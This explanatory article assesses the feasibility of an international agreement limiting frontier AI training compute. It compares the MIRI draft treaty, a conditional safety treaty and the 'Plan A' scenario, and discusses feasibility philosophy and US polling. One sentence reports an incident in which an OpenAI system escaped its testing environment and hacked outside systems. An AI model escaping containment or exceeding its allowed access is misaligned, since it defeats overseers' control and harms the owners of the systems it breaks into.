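# How to judge whether an international agreement on frontier AI training compute is feasible

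## What an agreement on training compute would limit

An international agreement on frontier AI training compute would commit states to limit the computing power that anyone in their territory may use to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Proposals for such agreements have multiplied since 2023. Most of the people proposing them worry that companies will build superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. They also doubt that any company or country will hold back while its rivals continue.

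As of December 2026, no international agreement limiting frontier AI training compute is in force. Hardly anyone denies that states could conclude one in principle, but people disagree about whether it is realistic, and they often have quite different agreements in mind.

### Counting the operations

An AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over and over until the model's outputs come closer to what its developers want. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which amounts to a single addition or multiplication. Four quantities give the total:

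training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the current scale. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run took nearly an octillion (10^27) operations, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026). The formula makes the Astra figure plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that the chips were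 from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. If each chip can perform at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

The largest known training run before Astra was xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. Epoch AI also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Other developers may have used more compute than Astra without disclosing it.

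The amount of compute used to train a model depends on what one counts. The usual figure covers only the final run that produces the model, not the experiments leading up to it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, counting experiments. Researchers also disagree about whether to count post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, and the compute a model uses when people run it. A treaty would have to define which of these count, because a developer near the limit would have an incentive to move work into any category left out.

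### Why treaty designers start from chips

An agreement would limit training compute because a developer can state the amount, and an inspector can check it, before the run begins. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. States would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers can't reliably tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then it may be too late.

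Compute also leaves far more physical evidence than an algorithm does. The H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the field's yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them running at half their top speed would need more than sixty years to complete a run on the scale of Astra. Finishing within months would take tens of thousands of chips in buildings with the power supply of a small city. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

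The supply of chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft treaty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Nearly every proposed agreement therefore centres on those two countries.

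An inventory of chips goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so any fixed limit on training compute becomes more permissive over time.

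### The MIRI draft: a ban far below the frontier

The strictest of the well-developed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles. They propose a pause in the strict sense, a halt to training beyond a set limit, which they expect might have to last for decades.

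Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would remain free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. A lower ceiling of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Many of these are free to download and no state could recall them, but a state could still stop people from making them much stronger.

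These limits would mean little if people could train on hardware that nobody knew about. So states would also have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose that size to fit the training limits. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that roughly doubles an H100's pace, 16 of the chips take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore slip past the point where monitoring starts, but would find it very slow going to reach the ban. Extending the same arithmetic upwards shows how far the draft's limits lie from the frontier and from existing law:

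| Training compute (FLOP) | What applies there | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on new training runs | 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: "systemic risk" rules begin | 20 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53: definition of a "frontier model" | 200 years |
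| almost 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra | about 2,000 years |

The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest known training run of 2026. When the draft appeared, that was just under the compute used to train some strong, freely available models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and a run of that size cost around a million dollars.

In a separate post, MIRI argues for such low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. "Scaling laws" predict how well a bigger model will guess the next piece of text, but they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and nobody has a dependable way to turn that score into a forecast of real-world abilities. MIRI does not yet regard today's best models as dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks they may be close to some of the abilities it fears most, above all the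 ability to do AI research unaided. It concludes that developers should slow down now because they don't know how close the danger is.

Algorithmic progress has been reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites but suspects is too low. MIRI imagined its treaty taking effect one or two years after publication. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what previously took 9 × 10^24. If the trend continued, it would close the thousandfold gap to Astra in a little over six years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a measure MIRI calls controversial and normally a bad idea.

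A reader of the post objected that the limit is well below anything existing regulation treats as frontier AI, so legislators would resist it. The reader also suspected that regulators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed, and replied that its post was mostly about safety. The numbers in the draft are therefore a judgement about what would be safe enough, not a forecast of what governments would sign.

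The low limit would also be harder to enforce, because a state would have to police far more people than the few companies at the frontier. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: oversight above a line

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and added their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also has a compute threshold, but developers could legally cross it and would then come under supervision.

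Government AI safety institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. The proposed treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and, according to the proposal, could work only if both the United States and China joined.

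The proposal does not specify a threshold but leaves the safety institutes to set and revise it. Other proposals in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Only about 30 models had crossed 10^25 by 2025, so at that level the institutes would deal with a few large companies. A threshold of 10^21 would require them to deal with a large part of the research community, because 16 H100s can perform that much computation in under a day.

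A conditional pause would demand less of states than the MIRI draft, but its demands are vaguer. A ban at 10^24 FLOP can be checked by counting operations, but under a conditional pause someone would have to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous, using tests that the paper describes as immature. The paper quotes the UK's own institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Two rival governments would have to accept each other's verdicts from such tests, even when a verdict might stop a national champion's most valuable product.

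### Plan A: a pause, then joint pacing

The third design comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario subtitled "Plan A" that a group of forecasters published in July 2026. They offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters want a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), in which companies in several countries keep building more capable systems, but slowly.

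Under the deal, according to an *Executive summary* of the plan, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the hardware side most fully. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

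The two governments then agree on a ceiling for how capable models may be, and both raise it at the same rate and at the same time. This is pacing, which means slowing AI progress without halting it. In the mid-2030s they pause for a while once systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe.

Plan A therefore differs from the MIRI draft on computing power, which both would control but Plan A would allow to keep growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that scaling compute is good so long as states coordinate and prepare in advance for the deal to break down. That preparation is the oddest part of the plan, and perhaps the hardest to imagine a government accepting. Under "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains it,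 the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them an encrypted signal. The aim is to let each side knock out the other's computing power if it catches the other cheating.

The plan has plenty of detail about making compute visible and holding it hostage, but hardly any about how the partners would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, calls the plan half a deal for this reason. A moving ceiling needs decision procedures more than a fixed ban does, since the partners have to agree on every change.

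The plan includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, presented as a serious and possibly better option. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the work preferred a version that would sharply restrict the supply of chips but leave algorithms mostly unrestricted, and guessed that it might gain 15 to 30 years.

### Three designs, three different demands

A government could accept one of these agreements and reject another. The MIRI draft would have the United States give up its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback, and would have both the United States and China forgo stronger general-purpose models for as long as the pause lasts. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a country could keep its lead if its models passed. Under Plan A, an American company would lose its trade secrets but could still develop its next model. China is behind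 in AI, so it might welcome an agreement that enforced parity, but it might still refuse to let its chips depend on a signal from Washington.

The technical burden of verification varies just as much. Clusters of a few dozen chips are far easier to hide than giant data centres, so inspectors who could verify compliance at Plan A's main sites might be unable to verify compliance with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

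Feasibility depends on the agreement, so anyone judging it should say which agreement they mean and how much of it. MIRI doesn't expect states to adopt its draft all at once, and concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. It suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A sceptic who rules out a worldwide ban at 10^24 FLOP may not object to notification of large runs.

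## Possible, feasible and likely: what a feasibility claim asserts

In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant pressed another to say whether a global pause was really infeasible. The other compared it to abolishing the US electoral college, the body of electors that formally chooses the president. No law of nature or rule of procedure forbids abolition, but two-thirds of each house of Congress would have to propose a constitutional amendment, and 38 of the 50 states would have to ratify it. The commenter, who wants the college abolished, considered this feasible in a technical sense but not really feasible for someone who wants it to happen. The same commenter admitted to having no watertight case against a pause, and doubted that anyone could have one, but thought a pause probably infeasible "at this time".

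People who call an agreement on training compute feasible or infeasible may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Congress, China and chips and still disagree about whether an agreement is feasible, because they mean different things by the word.

| The agreement is... | What the claim asserts | What would refute it |
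| --- | --- | --- |
| possible | Neither logic, nature nor the limits of technology rule it out | Proof that some essential part of it cannot work |
| feasible | Particular actors would have a fair chance of bringing it about by a given date if they tried | Evidence that a serious attempt by those actors would probably fail |
| likely | It will probably happen | Evidence that the actors will not try, or would fail |
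| desirable | The world would be better with it than without it | Evidence that it would do more harm than good |

An action can be feasible without being likely or desirable. For example, a surprise nuclear attack is feasible for several governments, but it is unlikely in any given year and extremely undesirable.

A useful notion of feasibility has to require more than possibility but less than likelihood. The philosopher Lawford-Smith (2011) pointed out that if "feasible" meant only "possible", almost everything political philosophers have proposed would count as feasible, including anarchist and communist utopias. If it meant "likely", a proposal would be infeasible whenever people weren't already on course to adopt it, so the abolition of slavery would have counted as infeasible for centuries.

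### The chance of success, given an attempt

In an influential account, *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions open to them, the outcomes they pursue and the historical context. They give two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). An outcome passes the categorical test if no hard constraint stops the agent from bringing it about. Hard constraints include the laws of logic and physics, and absolute limits such as the size of a budget. The comparative test ranks the outcomes that pass. One outcome is more feasible than another if the agent pursuing it would be more likely to succeed, supposing that both agents try. Soft constraints are features of the economy, the institutions or the culture that lower this likelihood without making success impossible.

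Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the comparative version as a conditional probability:

feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome | best action available to the agent)

"Best" here means most likely to produce the outcome. To judge whether someone can break a window, one asks what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they stared at it. An outcome then passes the categorical test if any available action gives it a probability above zero. Lawford-Smith thinks this weak test rules out little in politics, since hardly any serious proposal has no chance, and would rather ask how feasible a proposal is. MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP passes the weak test, as does abolishing the electoral college.

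The formula also explains how an outcome can be fairly feasible and very unlikely. Suppose that no agreement will come about unless an American president tries for one. Then:

P(agreement) = P(president tries) × P(agreement | president tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a president trying to get a deal, and that a determined president would have a 30% chance of succeeding. The likelihood of a deal is then 3%. A forecaster would be right to bet against a deal, but a president who took 3% as the chance of an attempt succeeding would underestimate it by a factor of ten.

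People also confuse feasibility with how little effort something takes. Putting all one's money on black at a casino takes no effort, yet the chance of doubling it is slightly under half. Lawford-Smith contrasts this with a husband who could spend all his time and resources staging his wife's favourite opera to try to save their marriage. It would exhaust him, but he could do it. Similarly, the expense of registering every cluster of chips in a country is not in itself evidence that a state couldn't do it, though it may well be a reason the state wouldn't want to.

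How feasible an action is depends largely on who attempts it. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint, but not the agent's own. In one of the paper's examples, Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, but Australia would struggle to take in North Korean immigrants because Kim will not let them out. By the same reasoning, it is highly feasible for Beijing to admit American inspectors to Chinese data centres, but much less feasible for Washington to get them in.

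Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together, so a claim that "humanity" could stop training larger models doesn't name an agent. A fruit-pickers' union qualifies, because it can organize to pick a vineyard before the grapes go bad, but scattered people who may or may not turn up do not. Lawford-Smith also declines to call global carbon neutrality feasible. Every country could take steps that would achieve it if all the others took them too, but calling it feasible on that basis would ignore the problem of getting them to act together. A compute agreement has the same structure. The United States and China could each register their own chips, but no body exists that could decide this for both of them, so the fact that each could do its part doesn't make the agreement feasible.

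A feasibility claim also needs a date. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class and learn to speak it later. States likewise cannot verify a treaty with equipment that nobody has built, but they can start building it. Hamlin makes a similar point about knowledge. Space flight was always physically possible, but people in the early twentieth century did not know enough to achieve it. An agreement that no government could carry out in 2026 might be feasible by 2030 if somebody does the preparatory work in between.

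### A government that could sign but will not

Leaving the agent's own motivation out of a feasibility claim can look like a trick. If a government flatly refuses to sign a treaty, knowing that it could sign seems to help very little.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defends the distinction while arguing against an old objection to socialism, that people are too selfish for it. Estlund proposes that a person can do something if, were they to try and not give up, they would tend to succeed. Ability in this sense requires more than possibility. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody can do it at will. A person can also be able to do something without being willing to do it. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise.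 Since only his selfishness stops him, Bill can take his rubbish to the dump, and his selfishness doesn't excuse him. This would still be true if everyone else were just as selfish.

A government can be in Bill's position. Suppose a president has the staff and authority to open talks with Beijing tomorrow but refuses because a slowdown would hurt the stock market before an election. On Estlund's account, the president can open talks, and the refusal doesn't rebut a critic who thinks the president ought to. If Beijing refused for similar reasons, both governments would still be unwilling rather than unable.

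This offers advocates of a treaty only limited reassurance. Estlund is concerned with what justice can require of people, and distinguishes principles from proposals. A principle may describe institutions that people ought to set up and comply with, even if they never will. A proposal, such as a draft treaty, recommends actually setting them up, and Estlund calls an institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will behave.

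Estlund borrows a case from two other philosophers to explain the difference. Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book and then write the review. But the professor will never write it, so many people think the professor should decline. A government may be in the same position. Perhaps it ought to sign a compute agreement and keep it. But if it would sign and then run a secret programme, signing could leave the world worse off than openly refusing, because other states might limit their own training in the belief that it was complying.

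Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects to the conditional approach for a different reason. Because it assumes that the agents try, it leaves out the many ordinary judgements about feasibility that concern obstacles to trying at all. A president whose own party would revolt at the first mention of a treaty faces such an obstacle. Estlund replied that being unable to bring oneself to do something does not entail being unable to do it.

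Estlund seems to be right about assigning blame. Wiens's account is better for deciding whether a campaign for a treaty is worth the effort, since campaigners gain little from knowing that a government would succeed if it wanted to. But Lawford-Smith's account can include most of Wiens's obstacles if the agent is the campaigner rather than the president. The president's unwillingness is then a soft constraint, because it is someone else's motivation. Hamlin also considers the difference between the two accounts relatively minor. The president's refusal therefore has no bearing on what the president could do, but it largely determines what campaigners could do. Public opinion matters to campaigners because it is one of the few things they can use to change the president's mind.

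Governments also differ from Bill in having many members. In another paper, *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012), Lawford-Smith imagines four furniture removers who have dropped a piano on a child and can lift it together but not alone. Each has a duty to lift only if he believes the others will too, though he may also have a duty to try to persuade them. Officials in a divided government are often in this position. Agency heads who expect Congress to refuse the money and the courts to block the inspections have little reason to do their part.

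"The United States won't sign" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the president doesn't want a deal, which on this account doesn't make the deal any less feasible for that president. It may also mean that the president wants a deal but the Senate would vote it down. In that case the agreement would be less feasible, because the president would try and fail.

### Three statements about slowing down

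The public argument over slowing AI is full of sentences that contain two or three of these claims at once.

In the abstract of their draft treaty, as published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say they believe it would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". They add that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The claim of technical sufficiency is about what would happen once the treaty was in force, not whether anyone could get it adopted. It would be false if, for example, someone could build superintelligence with less than 10^24 FLOP or on hardware that inspectors would miss. The claim about political will describes the present, and a government that came out in favour would refute it. Neither is a claim that the agreement is feasible or infeasible.

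The paper says that the draft treaty would work if states implemented it today, and that states are not willing to do so today. Political will might grow as AI becomes more alarming, but algorithmic progress will meanwhile erode the treaty's limits. To show that the treaty is feasible in any useful sense, a case for it has to show that there is some period when governments are willing and the limits still hold.

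In September 2026 several heads of leading AI companies said that development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the companies could "in theory" slow the progress of their models at any time, but competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump hindered a coordinated effort. For an individual company, "in theory" is too weak. If OpenAI decided to train its next model more slowly, it would almost certainly succeed, so slowing down is highly feasible for OpenAI. The profit motive might make a company unwilling to slow down, which makes slowing down less likely but no less feasible for that company.

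For each company, its rivals' motives and the White House's attitude are soft constraints on a joint slowdown, and evidently strong ones. The pessimism about coordination would be wrong if one company seriously offered to slow down on condition that the others did too, and they accepted, but a single company slowing down alone would not refute it.

The third statement comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The last two reasons bear only on whether a pause is desirable. The first is a good argument against a pause that only democracies would observe, but it counts against a joint pause only if China would refuse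 one or cheat on it, and Amodei doesn't argue for that in the sentence. So he asserts that a pause is infeasible but argues mostly that it is undesirable. Anthropic stands to lose a lot of money from a pause, which is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Anthropic evidently can stop, so Amodei must mean that a halt by everybody is infeasible. To refute that, one would have to name the actors and show that an attempt by them had a fair chance, for example because Beijing would accept a verified halt if Washington offered one. To refute the claim that a pause is undesirable, one would need evidence that the danger of carrying on outweighs the benefits that a pause would delay. Refuting one claim would not necessarily refute the other.

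Amodei does not reject international agreements outright. In a September essay, ABC News reported, he ranked several kinds by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop their own successors would be harder still. This ranking is a comparative judgement in Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's sense, and it is more informative than a verdict on "a pause" because it shows which agreements would be easier. The speed limit, the hardest of the three, is also the closest to a cap on training compute.

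### What a written scenario can test

Writing a plan out in detail, year by year, is another way to find out whether it could work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, calls this "scenario scrutiny". In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said that many plans fail, or at least turn out to have unexpected problems, once somebody works through what carrying them out would involve. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, and each step was the group's best guess at what would happen next. The newer one, *AI 2040*, "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", he said. In that scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, the candidates debate several strategies, and whoever wins carries out the plan.

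This kind of exercise can reveal faults in a design that are easy to miss in a two-page summary of a treaty. Suppose the deal holds for some years and then collapses in a crisis over Taiwan. By then the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it roughly ten times as fast. A deal that failed late could therefore set off a faster race than the one it had prevented. Plan A's arrangements for countries to destroy each other's data centres are meant to address this problem.

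Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political transformation the policy depends on. Friedman thinks *AI 2040* treats a shared fear as if it were an agreement. Both governments might dread losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects whose military sites. Chinese leaders might also understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection, whereas Friedman reads *AI 2040* as assuming that they would come round once they saw the stakes.

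Friedman's other main complaint is that governments are capable of some tasks and not others, and that fear does not give them the abilities they lack. China is good at directing firms and building infrastructure, and bad at truthful disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less power to reorganise private companies quickly, because Congress, the courts and the individual states all have a say. Plan A requires each country to acquire the other's strengths within a few years.

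On the conditional account of feasibility, only some of the scenario's stipulations are mistakes. Asking whether a president could bring about Plan A means supposing that the president tries, so the scenario can legitimately assume an alarmed and determined president. It cannot assume that Beijing will cooperate, that Congress will comply, or that Canada and Mongolia will be happy to host other countries' data centres as hostages, because a feasibility judgement has to estimate how willing those other agents are. Friedman's objection is strongest against these assumptions and weaker against the assumption that the president wants the deal. The objection also doesn't undermine the engineering lessons, since a plan can be well prepared for the agreement's collapse and still have no route to adoption.

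Friedman reports that the authors individually give Plan A between a 3% and a 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The 3% to 15% estimates measure likelihood, combining the chance that governments try with the chance that they succeed. The 48% estimate concerns whether a deal would last, which Lawford-Smith counts as part of feasibility because people have hardly brought about an outcome if it immediately falls apart.

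A plan can also become more or less likely without changing. By the time of the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. These changes followed an incident in July, when an OpenAI system escaped its testing environment and hacked into outside systems. The incident presumably made governments more likely to want to inspect data centres, although it didn't show anyone how to do so.

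Friedman does not rule out cooperation with China, but thinks a credible scenario would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Plan A would be a distant possible endpoint. Kokotajlo conceded something similar when speaking to Lawfare, though without mentioning Friedman. One of his possible regrets about *AI 2040* is that nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He now thinks it more realistic for the United States to seriously regulate its own companies first, partly because a working domestic system would make a deal with China easier.

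He would also like policymakers to go beyond scenarios and run war games, in which someone tries to make the plan fail. His example is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese attack. The planners dismissed this result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know. In a war game of Plan A, people with no stake in the plan's success, rather than those who wrote it, would decide what Beijing and Congress do, though they would still be guessing at how the real governments would act.

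## Public salience: whether voters care enough

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Campaigners for an agreement on training compute hope to turn that opinion into pressure on a president. Sceptics, including some who would like a pause themselves, think this won't work because voters care much more about other things. Their doubt is about salience (how much people care about an issue relative to others) rather than support (which side they take).

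A policy can be popular and still lose votes. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want AI to slow down, and a president signs a treaty that slows it. Unemployment then rises a little. If the treaty wins over two of every 100 voters and the job losses drive away five, the president loses a net three votes per 100.

Low salience mainly makes a president less likely to seek an agreement. It has less effect on a determined president's chances of success, although a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators also pay attention to public opinion. The test applies mostly to the United States, since China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

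### What the polls measure

Pollsters measure support by asking people whether they favour something or how they feel about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States and only 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone between 24 and 28 September 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a majority that large.

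In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to prioritise economic growth. About half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China. These ratings are encouraging for advocates of a limit, but respondents could call every goal important without giving anything up.

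Gallup measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The question is open-ended, so AI registers only if people think of it unprompted, and it hardly does. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no category for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5% in each month from May to July 2026 and 1% in each month from August to October. In the latest figures, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living.

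Gallup's question about the country's main problem probably understates how much AI matters to people. Someone who expects AI to take their job might answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill might answer "the cost of living". The question also can't distinguish a voter who would put AI second from one who would put it fiftieth. Still, far more people think AI is moving too fast (64%) than name technology as the main problem (1%).

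Neither question shows what people would give up for a slowdown. To find out, a pollster would have to ask, for example, whether they would accept slower wage growth or a smaller pension in return for a halt to larger training runs. Even the closest questions from 2026 did not present such a trade-off. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), about four in five voters put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation, but the choice involved no stated sacrifice.

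Voters in the Fox News poll were also split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, with 51% in favour and 49% preferring that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Support for regulating AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for an international agreement.

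A Politico poll did mention a price, though for building AI infrastructure rather than for slowing AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. If people are as sensitive to the costs of a slowdown, the 64% could shrink quickly once those costs became clear.

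### The sceptical argument

The commenter who compared a pause to abolishing the electoral college also gave a compact version of the case from salience, describing anti-AI sentiment as "a mile wide and an inch deep". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Dislike of AI is broad but shallow.
2. A limit strict enough to matter would have visible economic costs.
3. Voters punish politicians for visible economic costs.
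4. Politicians will therefore prefer symbolic measures, such as rules on how much water data centres use, that do little about dangerous models.

The polling supports the claim that dislike is shallow, at least for now. It may be shallow partly because most people don't know much about AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, described Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". Opinions on data centres also look unsettled. Just before the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, compared with 28% in Politico's poll. Differences in wording and timing may explain much of this gap, but they would have less effect on people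 with firm views.

Advocates of a limit can reply that an agreement would take years to negotiate, so what voters care about in 2028 may matter more than what they cared about in 2026. Some measures of concern are clearly rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that 70% of Americans now consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Over the same period, they became more likely to think that AI does more harm than good and less likely to trust businesses to use it responsibly, so greater familiarity hasn't made people more comfortable with it.

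Public concern about AI is growing, but much of it is about jobs. People worried about their jobs might be satisfied by retraining, unemployment insurance or a tax on automation, none of which requires a treaty with China. In Politico's poll, higher electricity costs and the risk of blackouts each worried more people than job losses did. Advocates of a compute limit need voters to care about problems that the limit would address. The eight in ten who want AI kept under human control come closer to this, but nobody knows how many of them would change their vote over it.

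The claim about economic costs depends heavily on the design of the agreement. A limit on new training runs would not by itself take away existing models. People could keep using them for programming, medicine and other work, and companies would keep finding new uses for them. The public would mostly lose improvements it hasn't yet seen, and people rarely protest about the lack of a product that nobody has made. Voters may therefore feel little economic loss from such a limit.

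That seems right about users but too optimistic about investors. Share prices reflect expected profits, so a credible ban on stronger models could cut the value of AI companies on the day governments announced it, and pension savers would notice. Work on unfinished data centres might stop too. A strict halt such as MIRI's would risk these effects much more than Plan A's pacing would. The sceptic's claim about costs is therefore quite strong against a sudden ban but much weaker against a gradual slowdown.

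Voters might not punish a president for those costs, even though they care about prices. About eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). But to punish a politician for a policy, voters have to connect the policy with its effects, and they often fail to. Many seem to vote on their general view of the president instead. In July 2026, 42% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and another 22% as a vote for him. One regulation's effect on growth would probably have little influence on such votes.

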